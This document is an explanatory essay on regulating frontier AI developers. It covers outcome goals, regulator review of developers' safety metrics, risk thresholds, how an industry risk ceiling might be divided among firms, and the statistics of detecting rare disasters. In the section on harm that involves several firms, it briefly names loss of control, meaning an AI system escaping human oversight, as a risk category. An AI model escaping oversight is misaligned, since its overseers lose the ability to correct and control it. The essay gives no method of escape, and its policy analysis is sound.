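# Outcome Goals and Regulator Review of AI Developers' Own Safety Metrics

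## The proposal and the kinds of regulation it draws on

The companies that build the most capable AI systems largely decide for themselves which safety precautions to take, and they also decide how to measure whether those precautions work. Some newer laws require them to write the precautions down, publish them and keep to them. One proposal for regulating these companies more closely would leave the choice of precautions and measurements where it is, and would give the regulator four tasks:

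1. It states outcome goals. An outcome goal describes the result the regulator wants in the world, such as a ceiling on the yearly chance of a mass-casualty event.
2. It sets an evaluation timeframe: a date or a triggering event, fixed in advance, at which it will judge whether its requirements are achieving the goal.
3. It reviews the safety metrics each firm has chosen, meaning the numbers the firm uses to track how safe its systems or practices are. The review asks whether the metrics are sound, relevant and honestly measured.
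4. It requires a reasoned link from the metrics to the goal, so that somebody has to explain why a better reading on the metric should make the disaster less likely.

The parts of the proposal depend on one another. The metrics need a goal to connect to, and a regulator with no set date can keep saying that its rules need more time.

### Developers and their safety frameworks

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains AI models at or near the highest current level of capability, such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google DeepMind. The term does not include a retailer that builds a customer-service chatbot on top of one of their models. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, argue that frontier AI statutes should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Covering developers suits a proposal about metrics because a company's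 habits of testing and record-keeping carry over from one model to the next.

A safety framework is a document in which a developer publishes which severe risks it tests for, what test results trigger action, and what action follows. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, came up with the idea, and the first framework appeared in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve frameworks; twenty companies had by then promised to produce one. Most frameworks use thresholds. For example, a model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology and chemistry if it gives a novice with basic technical training meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat, compared with the tools available in 2021. OpenAI promises not to release such a model until safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. For models that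 reach a higher threshold, "Critical", OpenAI also requires safeguards during development.

Each company decides for itself how much safety is enough and how to tell whether it has been achieved. Nine of the twelve frameworks in METR's comparison contain capability thresholds, and eight contain conditions for halting development. xAI and Magic rely heavily on numerical benchmarks, whereas Microsoft uses qualitative thresholds and defends them as more flexible while the science is at an early stage. All twelve frameworks also include provisions for revising them. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the version of its framework that METR had read.

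### Three ways to write a safety rule

In *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) distinguish three stages at which a government can intervene to make firms safer: a firm's planning, its actions, and the results of its activity for society.

Prescriptive regulation targets the acting stage by requiring firms to take specific actions. For example, a rule might require employers to put up a hazard sign in a certain colour scheme. An inspector can check compliance at a glance, but the sign may do little for safety if nobody walks past it.

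Outcome-based regulation, also called performance-based regulation, requires firms to achieve a result and lets them choose how. For example, a building code might require that everyone can leave a building within a set number of minutes, and let the architect choose between wider stairs, more doors or a different layout. According to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026), the only judgment needed in the pure form of this approach is whether the outcome has been achieved.

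Management-based regulation applies earlier, at the planning stage. Firms must analyse their own risks, plan against them and, usually, follow the plan. Food hygiene is a familiar example. US meat inspectors traditionally examined carcasses by sight and smell, which are poor ways to detect bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture issued rules that shifted more of the work to meat and poultry plants. Each plant lists what could contaminate the food at every stage of processing and identifies the points where it can remove or reduce the hazard. For each of those points it sets a limit, such as a minimum cooking temperature, decides how often to check it, and writes down what it will do if a reading breaches the limit. The department does not approve the plan beforehand, but it may inspect the plan and the records, take its own samples, and find the plant in violation if the plan does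 not meet the rules.

A safety framework has much the same parts: hazards, limits, checks, and a response to a failed check. But management-based rules vary a good deal in what they demand, so the resemblance does not settle how demanding a rule about frameworks would be. Coglianese and Lazer describe a Massachusetts law that required firms to write a plan for reducing their use of toxic chemicals and have a state-authorized planner certify it. Firms did not have to carry out the plan, and the public could not read it. Federal rules on chemical accidents, written after the 1984 disaster at Bhopal in India, go further and require firms to certify their operating procedures every year and arrange a compliance audit every three years.

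### Means and ends, narrow and broad

The three labels work well enough on clear-cut examples, but in practice people use them loosely. This matters for AI because a rule can sound as if it requires safety when it requires only a plan. A committee of the US National Academies tried to clear up the confusion in *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries* (Transportation Research Board, 2018). The report recounts how regulators and companies described the same rules variously as "risk-based", "goal-based", "management-based" and "performance-based". The committee set the labels aside and classified rules by two features.

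Rules differ in two ways. The first is whether a rule commands a means (an action to take or avoid) or an end (a result to achieve or avoid). The second is breadth. A narrow ("micro") rule targets a single contributor to the harm, and a broad ("macro") rule directs the firm's attention to the harm as a whole. Combining these distinctions gives four types of rule.

| | Means | Ends |
|---|---|---|
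| Narrow | Install a particular type of valve | Keep sulphur dioxide emissions below a set level |
| Broad | Establish and run a safety management programme | Keep the workplace free from recognized hazards |

Prescriptive regulation belongs in the top left cell and management-based regulation in the bottom left. Outcome-based regulation, in the wide sense, covers the whole right-hand column, though the committee's list of common names puts "performance-based" mainly in the upper cell and "outcome-based" in the lower. Rules in the lower right cell give little guidance on what to do and work mostly through liability or penalties after something has gone wrong. The committee doubted that such rules are enough for catastrophes, because a firm may not believe the accident will happen, and bankruptcy limits what it can pay if it does.

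Pipeline integrity rules show why the classification is useful. After a series of major pipeline failures, the US pipeline regulator began in 2000 to require operators of large systems to set up integrity-management programmes. Operators must find and assess defects in their pipes and decide which to repair first, paying particular attention to places where a leak would seriously harm people or natural resources. The regulator calls these rules "performance-based", but the committee classifies them under broad means. Like outcome-based rules, they let operators choose their methods, but they do not require operators to keep failures below any particular frequency. Many committee members had initially thought that rules labelled "performance-based" required certain safety outcomes.

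A lack of freedom over method is also an unreliable sign that a rule requires a means rather than an end. In *Designing Safety Regulations for High-Hazard Industries*, a talk on the committee's work, Coglianese (2019) notes that a rule requiring an end is no more flexible than one requiring a means if only one method can currently reach that end.

### When management-based rules make sense

Coglianese and Lazer point out that the kind of rule would not matter if a government could research, write and enforce rules at no cost. It matters because each kind requires the regulator to find out something different, which costs money. An outcome-based rule is workable if the regulator can measure, at low cost, the result it cares about or something that closely tracks it. A prescriptive rule is workable if firms are alike and change little over time, because one set of instructions can then suit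 them all. The case for management-based rules is strongest when the regulator cannot easily measure the result and firms differ widely or change fast. The firms then know much more than the government about how to prevent the harm, and the rule is meant to put that knowledge to use.

Results are hard to measure for frontier AI. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* accepts that objective yardsticks exist for some uses, such as reading medical scans, where a regulator could set a minimum standard, but most human activities have no agreed yardstick. Severe risks are even harder to measure. According to Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, there is no settled science of assessing frontier systems: models max out the benchmarks, results carry unreported uncertainty, and a certificate means little once the system changes. Institute for Security and Technology's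 *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of a proposed federal framework, adds that there are no agreed methods even for evaluating capability in cyberattack and in chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The framework would have a government body develop these methods later, together with the firms it will be measuring. Disasters are also rare, so a regulator cannot measure safety by counting them.

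It is less clear whether frontier developers differ widely. Coglianese and Crum (2025), in *Leashes, not guardrails*, argue for management-based regulation of AI largely because the technology is so varied, and their examples include self-driving cars, hiring software and social media feeds. Frontier developers are a much smaller group, and they all train large general-purpose models. If only differences between firms mattered, a regulator might well write one set of instructions for a dozen companies. But the condition also covers change over time, and frontier AI easily meets that part, because a rule that prescribed a particular test could be out of date within a model generation or two.

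Meeting the two conditions makes management-based rules the natural candidate but does not ensure that they work. Coglianese and Lazer call the benefits potential because a firm that knows how to reduce a danger may have no reason to pay for doing so, or to tell the regulator what it knows. Evidence from other fields is encouraging but limited. Coglianese and Crum cite studies that found less toxic air pollution in states with planning laws and fewer foodborne illnesses after the food-safety rules. These results are a weak guide to rare catastrophes, however, because pollution and food poisoning are common enough to count. The National Academies committee found little systematic research on how well any of the four types performs. These sources are also not fully independent of one another, because Cary Coglianese co-wrote the 2003 and 2025 articles, sat on the committee, and devised the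 scheme from which the committee adapted its table.

### What the proposal adds

Laws that require a safety framework are management-based, and in the committee's terms they command a broad means. California's law obliges large frontier developers to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" a framework. The framework must describe how the company defines the thresholds at which a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and the company decides where those thresholds lie. Unlike the Massachusetts toxics law, California's requires firms to follow their plans, but a company whose thresholds are too lax can still comply in full. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, claims that no existing law or proposal requires a developer's practices to address the risks adequately.

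The proposal keeps the framework and adds a stated result to judge it against. This need not make the rule outcome-based. The committee defined a regulation as a binding command rather than a statement of a goal, and it treated the choice of goal as separate from the choice of rule. A regulator can prescribe equipment or require the result directly, whether it wants to cut a risk by half or by 90 percent.

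Suppose the pipeline regulator adopted the four parts. It might announce a goal of halving serious failures within ten years. Operators would keep running their integrity programmes and choosing what to track, perhaps how many dangerous defects they find per mile and how quickly they repair them. The regulator would check that these figures were honest, and would want an argument that faster repairs lead to fewer ruptures. After ten years it would look at the failure rate. If failures had not fallen by half, it would have to change its rules, but it would not fine an operator for the missed target if that operator had followed the existing rules. It would penalise operators for breaching duties within their control, such as following the plan and reporting the figures truthfully.

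An outcome goal can be useful even if nobody is penalized for missing it, partly because the regulator has to say in advance what would count as failure. The goal also gives the regulator a standard for reviewing companies' metrics. The committee's advice on precursors, the less serious and more frequent events such as near misses that lie on the path to a disaster, supports this view. The committee concluded that data on precursors may track major accidents too loosely to support an enforceable target, but may still help a regulator see what effect its rules are having. The distinction between reviewing metrics and prescribing them could blur in practice, because a regulator that kept rejecting a company's metrics until only one remained would in effect be prescribing that one.

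The most similar published schemes give the regulator a different role. In those that Institute for Law & AI's *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* describes, the state sets safety outcomes and licenses private bodies, called independent verification organizations, which compete to certify developers against those outcomes. Gillian Hadfield has developed the idea under the name "regulatory markets", and the nonprofit Fathom has turned a version by Dean Ball into model legislation. Americans for Responsible Innovation's own blueprint instead has the federal government set binding standards for each developer's framework. The proposal discussed here uses outcome goals, as the licensing schemes do, but has the regulator itself examine the metrics. Unlike the blueprint, it lets each developer propose those metrics.

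## What an outcome goal for AI safety could say

Before a regulator can judge its rules against an outcome goal, it has to write the goal down. This is hard because much of what companies report about AI safety describes their own efforts, such as running hundreds of tests or installing a new filter, which may not make people any safer.

### Activities, outputs and outcomes

An activity is something a firm does, such as running tests. An output is what the activity produces, such as an installed safeguard. An intermediate outcome is a change outside the firm that in turn affects the final harm, such as a fall in successful misuse attempts. The final outcome is the harm itself, such as deaths. Counts of activities and outputs are both output measures because they record what a firm or regulator did.

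One example is ransomware, where criminals break into an organisation's network, lock its files and demand payment. A capable AI model could help them do it.

| | Ransomware example | What the figure can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Activity | The developer runs 500 simulated break-ins with its model | Tests can find a danger without removing it |
| Output | The developer checks customers' identities and blocks requests for help with attacks | Criminals may use stolen accounts or disguise their requests |
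| Intermediate outcome | Fewer criminals break into networks with the model's help | They may switch to another model, or do more damage per break-in |
| Final outcome | Victims lose less money, and fewer hospital patients come to harm when systems fail | Losses may fall because organisations keep better backups |

Capability test results do not fit anywhere in the table. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) uses a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network. No model released before 2026 completed it. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in two of ten attempts and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in six of ten. These results show what a model could do, but the harm also depends on who can use the model and how well its targets defend themselves. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) similarly criticizes safety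 frameworks for setting thresholds that use capability as a stand-in for risk and often neglect the surrounding threats. A rule requiring extra safeguards for any model that passes a certain test could be good, but it does not state an outcome.

Final outcomes need careful definition too. Anterola and colleagues put global cybercrime damage at about $500 billion a year, based on an estimate with a 90 percent confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Victims reported only $16.6 billion of losses to the FBI in 2024. The larger figure also includes spending on defence, so a hospital's purchase of better security software would count as part of the harm under a goal of reducing that figure.

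### Four forms a goal can take

A regulator could set a ceiling on probability, for example by requiring that the chance of an AI-assisted attack killing more than 1,000 people stay below 1 in 10,000 a year. Aviation and nuclear power already have ceilings of this kind. Ziosi and colleagues report that in the United States, the chance of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing its flight and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In the UK nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year is "unacceptable" and one below 1 in a million is "broadly acceptable". Between the two figures, operators must reduce the risk as far as reasonably practicable.

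An industry meets a probability ceiling if a credible estimate of the risk falls below it. A year without a disaster does not show that the ceiling was met, since even with an annual risk of 1 in 100, about 99 years in 100 would be free of disaster. The amount of harm a ceiling allows also depends on its unit. A ceiling per flight-hour allows twice as many expected crashes if people fly twice as much, but a ceiling per year does not. AI use is growing quickly, so a ceiling per conversation and a ceiling per year could soon allow very different amounts of harm.

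A ceiling on expected harm also takes severity into account. Anterola and colleagues calculate expected harm separately for each kind of attack:

expected harm per year = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × harm per success

They then subtract the harm that would have occurred without AI. Suppose that without AI, criminals would make 10,000 attempts a year, succeed 2 percent of the time and cause 200,000 dollars of damage per success. The expected harm is 40 million dollars. If AI raises the number of attempts to 15,000 and the success rate to 4 percent, the expected harm rises to 120 million, so AI is responsible for 80 million. Developers would meet a goal that capped the additional harm at 100 million, but not one that capped it at 50 million.

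Because expected harm is an average, it doesn't distinguish steady losses from rare catastrophes. An activity that kills 100 people every year has the same expected death toll as one with a 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing a million. A regulator mainly concerned about catastrophe would therefore also want a ceiling on the probability of very large events.

A less demanding goal requires only a direction of change, such as fewer successful AI-assisted break-ins in 2028 than in 2026. The regulator doesn't need to estimate the total risk, but it has to specify whether it is counting all break-ins or break-ins per user. If the number of users triples, the rate per user can fall by a third even though there are twice as many break-ins. The regulator also has to choose a baseline. European transport regulation has a principle that a new system must be at least as safe as the existing state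 of the art. AI developers variously compare their models with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a competitor's. Ziosi and colleagues warn that total risk can rise unnoticed if the baseline keeps shifting. A goal that names a fixed year avoids this.

Finally, a goal can be qualitative, for instance that the risk from frontier AI should be "acceptable". Whoever has the authority to judge then decides whether the goal has been achieved, and two regulators could disagree about the same evidence. *From Principles to Rules* (Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) discusses the same trade-off for requirements on developers. A principle such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure" adapts to new circumstances, but it gives developers less certainty and costs more to enforce than a specific rule. The paper recommends starting mainly with principles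 under close oversight and adding rules over time. It assumes, among other things, that regulators are better at assessing a company's practices than at writing detailed rules, and regulator review relies on the same assumption.

### The nuclear safety goals of 1986

A regulator does not have to choose between words and numbers. In 1986 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, or NRC, published a policy statement that set broad safety goals and gave two numerical objectives for determining whether the industry had achieved them:

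- For an average person living near a nuclear plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of prompt death from the other accidents that Americans generally face.
- For the population near a plant, the risk of dying of cancer because of the plant's operation should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of dying of cancer from all other causes.

Suppose that other accidents kill 5 in every 10,000 people each year. The ceiling on prompt deaths is then 5 in every 10 million people each year, which would average one death per century in a town of 20,000 people next to a plant.

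The Commission considered comments from the public and the industry in setting the 0.1 percent figure, which it did not derive from physics. Many industry commenters wanted 1 percent because they thought 0.1 percent would be hard to achieve. The Commission published the final goals after a two-year evaluation period.

The policy statement was not a regulation. According to the NRC, it mainly influenced the guidelines for "backfit" analyses, which help the agency decide whether to require changes at existing plants. This makes it a close precedent for the proposal, in which the outcome goal is meant for judging the rules, not for punishing individual firms. Nuclear regulators also use intermediate outcomes. Many countries set their goals mainly for how often a reactor core is damaged, which can happen without killing anyone.

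The numbers would transfer badly to AI. A reactor accident mostly threatens people nearby, but an AI-assisted attack could happen anywhere. If a regulator applied the ceiling of 5 in 10 million to a country of 340 million people, it would allow an average of 170 deaths a year. A 1 in 10,000 yearly chance of an event that killed 1.7 million people would also meet that ceiling. The NRC's method is more useful. The NRC compared a new risk with risks that people already lived with, and set the ceiling at a small fraction of them.

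### Risk thresholds for AI since 2024

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, proposed similar limits for AI, called risk thresholds, which directly limit the amount of risk. In one of their examples, the likelihood of cybercriminals using an AI system to cause a given amount of economic damage must not rise by more than a given number of percentage points. They thought risk thresholds were more principled than capability thresholds but harder to evaluate reliably, so they advised companies to use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and to rely mainly on capability thresholds for decisions.

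Later proposals filled in some of the steps. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (2025) starts from a risk tolerance, the total risk society is willing to accept from AI systems. Developers would translate it into indicators of how dangerous a model is, each with a target for how well their safeguards must work. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) adds that thresholds should include a margin of safety, because estimates of both the risk and the effect of safeguards are uncertain. An OECD article also called *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* reports that participants in discussions around the AI Action Summit saw difficulties in setting thresholds like those for nuclear power and aviation.

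Most companies have not adopted the idea. In 2025, *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* reported that no AI developer explicitly set a risk tolerance of this kind. Google DeepMind's threshold for cyberattacks comes closest. It refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale" but does not define how much harm is severe. OpenAI's thresholds for cyberattacks describe what a model can do. Anthropic dropped its cyber category in February 2026 but still tests for cyber capabilities.

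Anterola and colleagues, who want a common minimum threshold for all developers, have made the most detailed attempt so far to produce numbers. They estimate the extra cybercrime that a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview would cause if anyone could use it. To keep that harm below 1 billion dollars a year, they calculate that its developer would have to cut effective exposure to about 1.5 percent of what public access would create. They chose most of the inputs themselves and call the result illustrative. They also acknowledge that their figure adds up harm over a year, whereas the billion dollars comes from California's definition of catastrophic risk, which concerns a single incident. They found too little evidence to propose a number for biological weapons.

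Their actual threshold for cyberattacks does not depend on the harm estimate. Its lowest level is a capability test, which a model triggers if its success rate on the 32-step attack is reliably above zero. To prevent one lucky run from triggering it, they require the lower confidence limit on the success rate to exceed zero. But under the statistical method they chose, a single success in any number of attempts puts that limit above zero, so one lucky run can still trigger it. Although the proposal is built around expected harm, it still relies mainly on capability thresholds, as Koessler and colleagues recommended two years earlier.

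### Harm that involves more than one firm

The examples so far have assumed that a regulator can tell whose model caused the harm, but often it will not be able to. An attacker might use one company's model to find a weakness in a network and another's to write the software that exploits it. The definition in Meta's 2025 framework can fail in such cases, because a model reaches the critical threshold only if the threat scenario "would not occur without this particular model". If either of two models would have been enough, neither meets the definition, even though together they have made the attack easy.

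*Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) compares this to the case of a worker employed at five asbestos mines, where exposure at any two would have caused his disease. Each mine could argue that he would have fallen ill anyway, but courts in some jurisdictions would still hold every mine liable for failing to protect him. An outcome goal can similarly count any event to which a frontier model materially contributed. The regulator would count the event once in the industry's total and could examine the conduct of every developer involved.

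An outcome goal also has to cover harm from released copies of models whose weights are public. The weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model on their own computers, copy it, retrain it and remove its safeguards. Anterola and colleagues account for this by multiplying expected harm by an exposure factor, which is 1 for a model that the public can reach through the developer's own service, lower for restricted access, and potentially higher than 1 for public weights. If a goal covered only models under a developer's control, a company could improve its record by publishing the weights. Because the developer cannot recall released copies, it has to make its case for safety before release.

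One company's public release can also limit how much its competitors' safeguards reduce risk. If criminals can already download a model that helps them, stronger safeguards on a similar model may do little good. OpenAI and Google DeepMind make this point in their frameworks, and as of October 2025 at least six of thirteen published frameworks referred in some way to competitors' models when assessing risk. OpenAI's framework, for example, allows the company to lower its safeguards if another developer releases a comparable model with weaker ones. OpenAI must first judge that doing so would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must stay more protective than the other developer.

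The argument is reasonable in principle, but Williams and colleagues show that it depends on several assumptions. Criminals would have to know about the more dangerous model, be able to switch to it easily, and gain nothing from using both. The company would also have to assess a rival's capabilities and safeguards from outside. The argument mostly fails for accidents, such as a chatbot giving harmful medical advice, because more users mean more people exposed. It also mostly fails for loss of control, where an AI system escapes human oversight. If one model carries a 1 percent chance of this, adding a second such model roughly doubles the total risk.

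An outcome goal for the whole industry handles these cases better than a goal for each firm, because the total includes every developer's contribution. Each firm remains responsible for its own safeguards, even if it cannot meet the goal alone. A developer abroad might still push the total over the ceiling, and domestic rules would not prevent it.

### Dividing an industry goal

An industry-wide goal doesn't determine how much of the risk each developer may cause. If the ceiling is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a catastrophe per year and there are five developers, equal shares would be 1 in 5,000 each. The regulator can safely add the shares up because the chance that at least one of several events happens never exceeds the sum of their separate chances, even if the events are connected.

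The shares do not cover catastrophes that need several firms' models, so the regulator would have to reserve part of the total for them. Reserving a fifth would shrink each developer's share to 1 in 6,250. If a sixth developer enters the market, either the other five have to become safer or the total has to rise. Without a fixed total, each company can call the risk it adds small while the combined risk grows.

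Equal shares also give a company with a hundred million users the same allowance as one with ten thousand. Sharing by usage would work well for accidents that become more common as more people use a model, but badly for biological weapons, since one capable user could be enough to carry out an attack. Aviation avoids dividing up a total by applying the same ceiling to every flight-hour, but the total risk then grows with traffic. A regulator could instead ask for the largest reductions from the firms that can make them most cheaply, but it would need to know their costs.

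A regulator could also set separate limits on the risks from cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, or a single limit on their combined risk. Koessler and colleagues note that rules for rocket launches once had separate limits, which were later merged into one. If one risk is hard to reduce, a single limit lets a developer compensate by reducing another, but the risks must be measured in a common unit.

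There is no accepted formula for dividing risk among developers, and Ziosi and colleagues list the accumulation of risk across the industry as an open problem. Rough shares are enough for this proposal, since the regulator would not fine a firm for exceeding its share. The risk still has to be divided somehow, because a developer cannot argue that its safeguards are good enough without knowing how much risk is left for everyone else.

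### Who sets the number

The main candidates for deciding how much risk is acceptable are the companies, the regulator, and some wider group. Companies know their systems best, and they currently decide. But knowing how large a risk is does not give a company special authority to decide how much of it other people should bear, and the company profits from releasing the system while outsiders bear much of the danger.

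Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice for setting the acceptable level of risk. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* also recommends that regulators set it, through a democratic process, and that developers publicly state their own tolerance until then. CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*, a study of the nuclear, food, pharmaceutical and aviation industries, found that government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk after weighing the risk against the technology's benefits.

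However, *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed 166 experts in 2024, found support for thresholds set by multiple stakeholders instead of by companies or governments alone. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* also favours broad deliberation. These views can be reconciled with a government decision. The NRC consulted widely and then set the figure itself, so that everyone knew who was responsible for it.

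Critics can fairly object that any such figure is arbitrary, since nothing about reactors required 0.1 percent rather than 1 percent. The usual reply is that a company that releases a model accepts whatever risk remains after its safeguards, whether or not anyone states a number. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* points out that outsiders mostly cannot tell what that level of risk is. If the regulator does not state a ceiling, each firm in effect sets its own, whereas a published ceiling can at least be criticised and changed.

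This reply is convincing about who should choose the ceiling, but it does not help with estimating the risk. Suppose the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 and reasonable estimates range from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. A company could choose favourable assumptions and announce that it had met the goal. If the regulator required the whole range to lie below the ceiling, the company would have to reduce the risk or produce better evidence. That requirement would make the goal much stricter, and for some risks nobody may yet know enough to meet it.

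## Rare disasters and the time needed to judge a rule

The simplest way to narrow a wide range of risk estimates is to wait and count disasters, but this works badly for events that happen once a decade or less. A regulator that writes a rule to prevent such events may see none for years, whether or not the rule does any good. Counting does work for car crashes, which injure thousands of people a day in the United States alone.

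### Ten years without a disaster

The standard model for counting rare events is the Poisson distribution, which assumes that events happen independently of one another and at a steady average rate. If the rate is λ events a year, then

chance of no events in T years = e^(−λT)

where e is about 2.718.

Suppose that disasters happen once a decade on average, and that a new rule halves the rate. The chance of a decade without a disaster rises from 37 percent (e^−1) to 61 percent (e^−0.5). Ten years without a disaster are therefore weak evidence that the rule works. Someone who started out thinking it equally likely that the rule had halved the rate or done nothing should now put the chance that it worked at about 62 percent. Even if the rule had doubled the rate, about one decade in seven would pass without a disaster.

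The same formula gives the highest rate that is still plausible after a period without a disaster. Statisticians usually use the rate that would produce such a record only 5 percent of the time, called the 95 percent upper bound. Setting e^(−λT) equal to 0.05 gives λT ≈ 3, so the upper bound is about 3/T. Ten years without a disaster therefore rule out only rates above 0.3 a year, which is three times the rate in the example before the rule existed. A regulator would need about 300 years without a disaster to show that the rate is below 0.01 a year, and about 30,000 to show that it is below 0.0001.

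A single disaster can be far more informative. If the ceiling is 1 in 10,000 a year and a disaster happens within five years, either the industry has exceeded the ceiling or an event with a 1 in 2,000 chance has occurred. Regulators can therefore learn quite quickly that an industry has breached a low ceiling, but they cannot confirm within any useful time that it has kept to one. A disaster still does not prove the rule useless, since the rate might have been higher without the rule.

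### How many events it takes to see an improvement

A regulator that judges a rule by counting events can credit a useless rule with an improvement that was only luck, which statisticians call a false alarm, or it can miss a real improvement. Statistical power is the chance of detecting a real improvement of a given size.

Suppose the regulator accepts a 5 percent chance of a false alarm and wants about 80 percent power to detect a halving of the event rate. It then has to watch long enough to expect about 20 events at the old rate, and conclude that the rule worked if it counts 12 or fewer. A useless rule would pass this test about 4 percent of the time, and a rule that halved the rate would pass 79 percent of the time. The wait for 20 expected events is 200 years for disasters that happen 0.1 times a year, and six months for a precursor that happens 40 times a year.

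The time needed to judge a rule also depends on the size of the improvement. The table shows results of the same test for larger and smaller falls, with at least 79 percent power in each row.

| Fall in the rate | Events expected at the old rate | Time at 0.1 events a year | Time at 40 events a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90 percent | 5 | 50 years | 6.5 weeks |
| 50 percent | 20 | 200 years | 6 months |
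| 20 percent | 140 | 1,400 years | 3.5 years |

These figures assume that the regulator already knows the old rate. If it has to estimate that rate from an earlier period of the same length, it needs about twice as many expected events in each period. For the precursor, that means a year of records from before the rule and a year from after it. A regulator that starts collecting data when its rule takes effect has no earlier records to compare with the new ones. The precursor must also track the disaster closely enough to be worth counting.

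In a Transportation Research Board report, the National Academies committee on high-hazard industries similarly found that changes in the risk of rare, severe events are "seldom discernible from incident data", and that data on near misses may not be available either. Its main example is the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig, which exploded in the Gulf of Mexico in April 2010, killing 11 workers. Until then, many observers had assumed that US offshore safety rules were working well, and only weeks earlier President Obama had said that new technology had made drilling significantly safer. The committee thought the weaknesses of the rules had been apparent in principle before the explosion, although they had not yet shown up in the incident data.

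Coglianese's *Reducing Risk with Management-Based Regulation* gives another reason not to rely on counting disasters. The regulator is trying to prevent deaths, so it should not use them to measure a firm's performance.

### What testing can show in advance

Developers can run tests before release instead of waiting for events in the world, but rare failures can also take too long to appear in tests. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered software that must have no more than a one in a billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Software that just meets this limit would run for about 10 billion hours, on average, before failing. Observing one failure would take 1,141,550 years with one copy running, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more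 than ten copies of the expensive systems they had in mind.

They also examined whether engineers could save time by fixing bugs and extrapolating the improvement. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input fell from 98 percent after the first fix to 0.08 percent after the sixth. If the trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

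Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a perfect test record should lead someone to expect. For a person with no prior view about a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derived

chance of a further t hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

A system that has run for 1,000 hours without failure has an even chance of running another 1,000 and a one in ten chance of running another 9,000. An engineer would need to have seen a billion hours without failure to have even odds of another billion. An engineer who tests for 1,000 hours and claims a million must therefore have got most of that confidence from somewhere else, such as a simple design or a long history of similar products.

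AI developers might also point out that their previous models caused no disasters. Littlewood and Strigini have a formula for this argument too. If a method has succeeded n times out of n and nothing else is known, the expected chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten safe releases give 11/12, which leaves a 1 in 12 chance that the next release will not be safe. Justifying a much lower estimate of that risk would require other knowledge about the model. Littlewood and Strigini considered even this reasoning optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones. In their analysis, combining a good history with a clean test raised confidence only modestly.

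These results have held up. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* reports that the international safety standard IEC 61508 recommends statistical testing for critical software, but accepts that it can almost never demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated how far self-driving cars would have to drive to show how their safety compares with that of human drivers. Human drivers in the United States were involved in 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock assumed a fleet of 100 self-driving cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour.

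- To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher than the human rate, the cars would need 275 million miles without a death, or 12.5 years. This is the 3/T rule with miles in place of years.
- To estimate a death rate of about that size to within 20 percent, they would need 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years.
- To show that they were 20 percent safer, with 80 percent power, they would need 11 billion miles, or about 500 years.

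Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so 3.9 million miles without an injury, or two months of driving, would show that the injury rate was no higher than human drivers' rate. Kalra and Paddock concluded that companies could not show that their cars were safe by test-driving alone, at least for deaths and injuries.

Ten years later, the figures look less hopeless because the fleets have grown. Quartz (2026) reported that Waymo's robotaxis had covered more than 220 million miles by March, with 94 percent fewer crashes causing serious or fatal injury than human drivers on the same routes. Waymo estimates that this amounts to 47 fewer such crashes, which implies that human drivers would have had at least 47, far more than the five expected events a regulator needs to detect a 90 percent fall. The evidence on deaths alone is still thin. At the national rate that Kalra and Paddock used,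 human drivers would have been involved in only 2.4 deaths over 220 million miles, so even a record with no deaths would not show with 95 percent confidence that the robotaxis' death rate is lower.

A record of no serious crashes can be weak evidence of safety when a fleet has driven few miles. Waymo calculated that human drivers would have had about 1.2 serious crashes over the miles its cars had driven in Atlanta, and its cars had none. But a fleet only as safe as human drivers would also have had about a 30 percent chance of having none. Waymo left Atlanta out of the graphs on its data page because the mileage was too small for statistically significant results.

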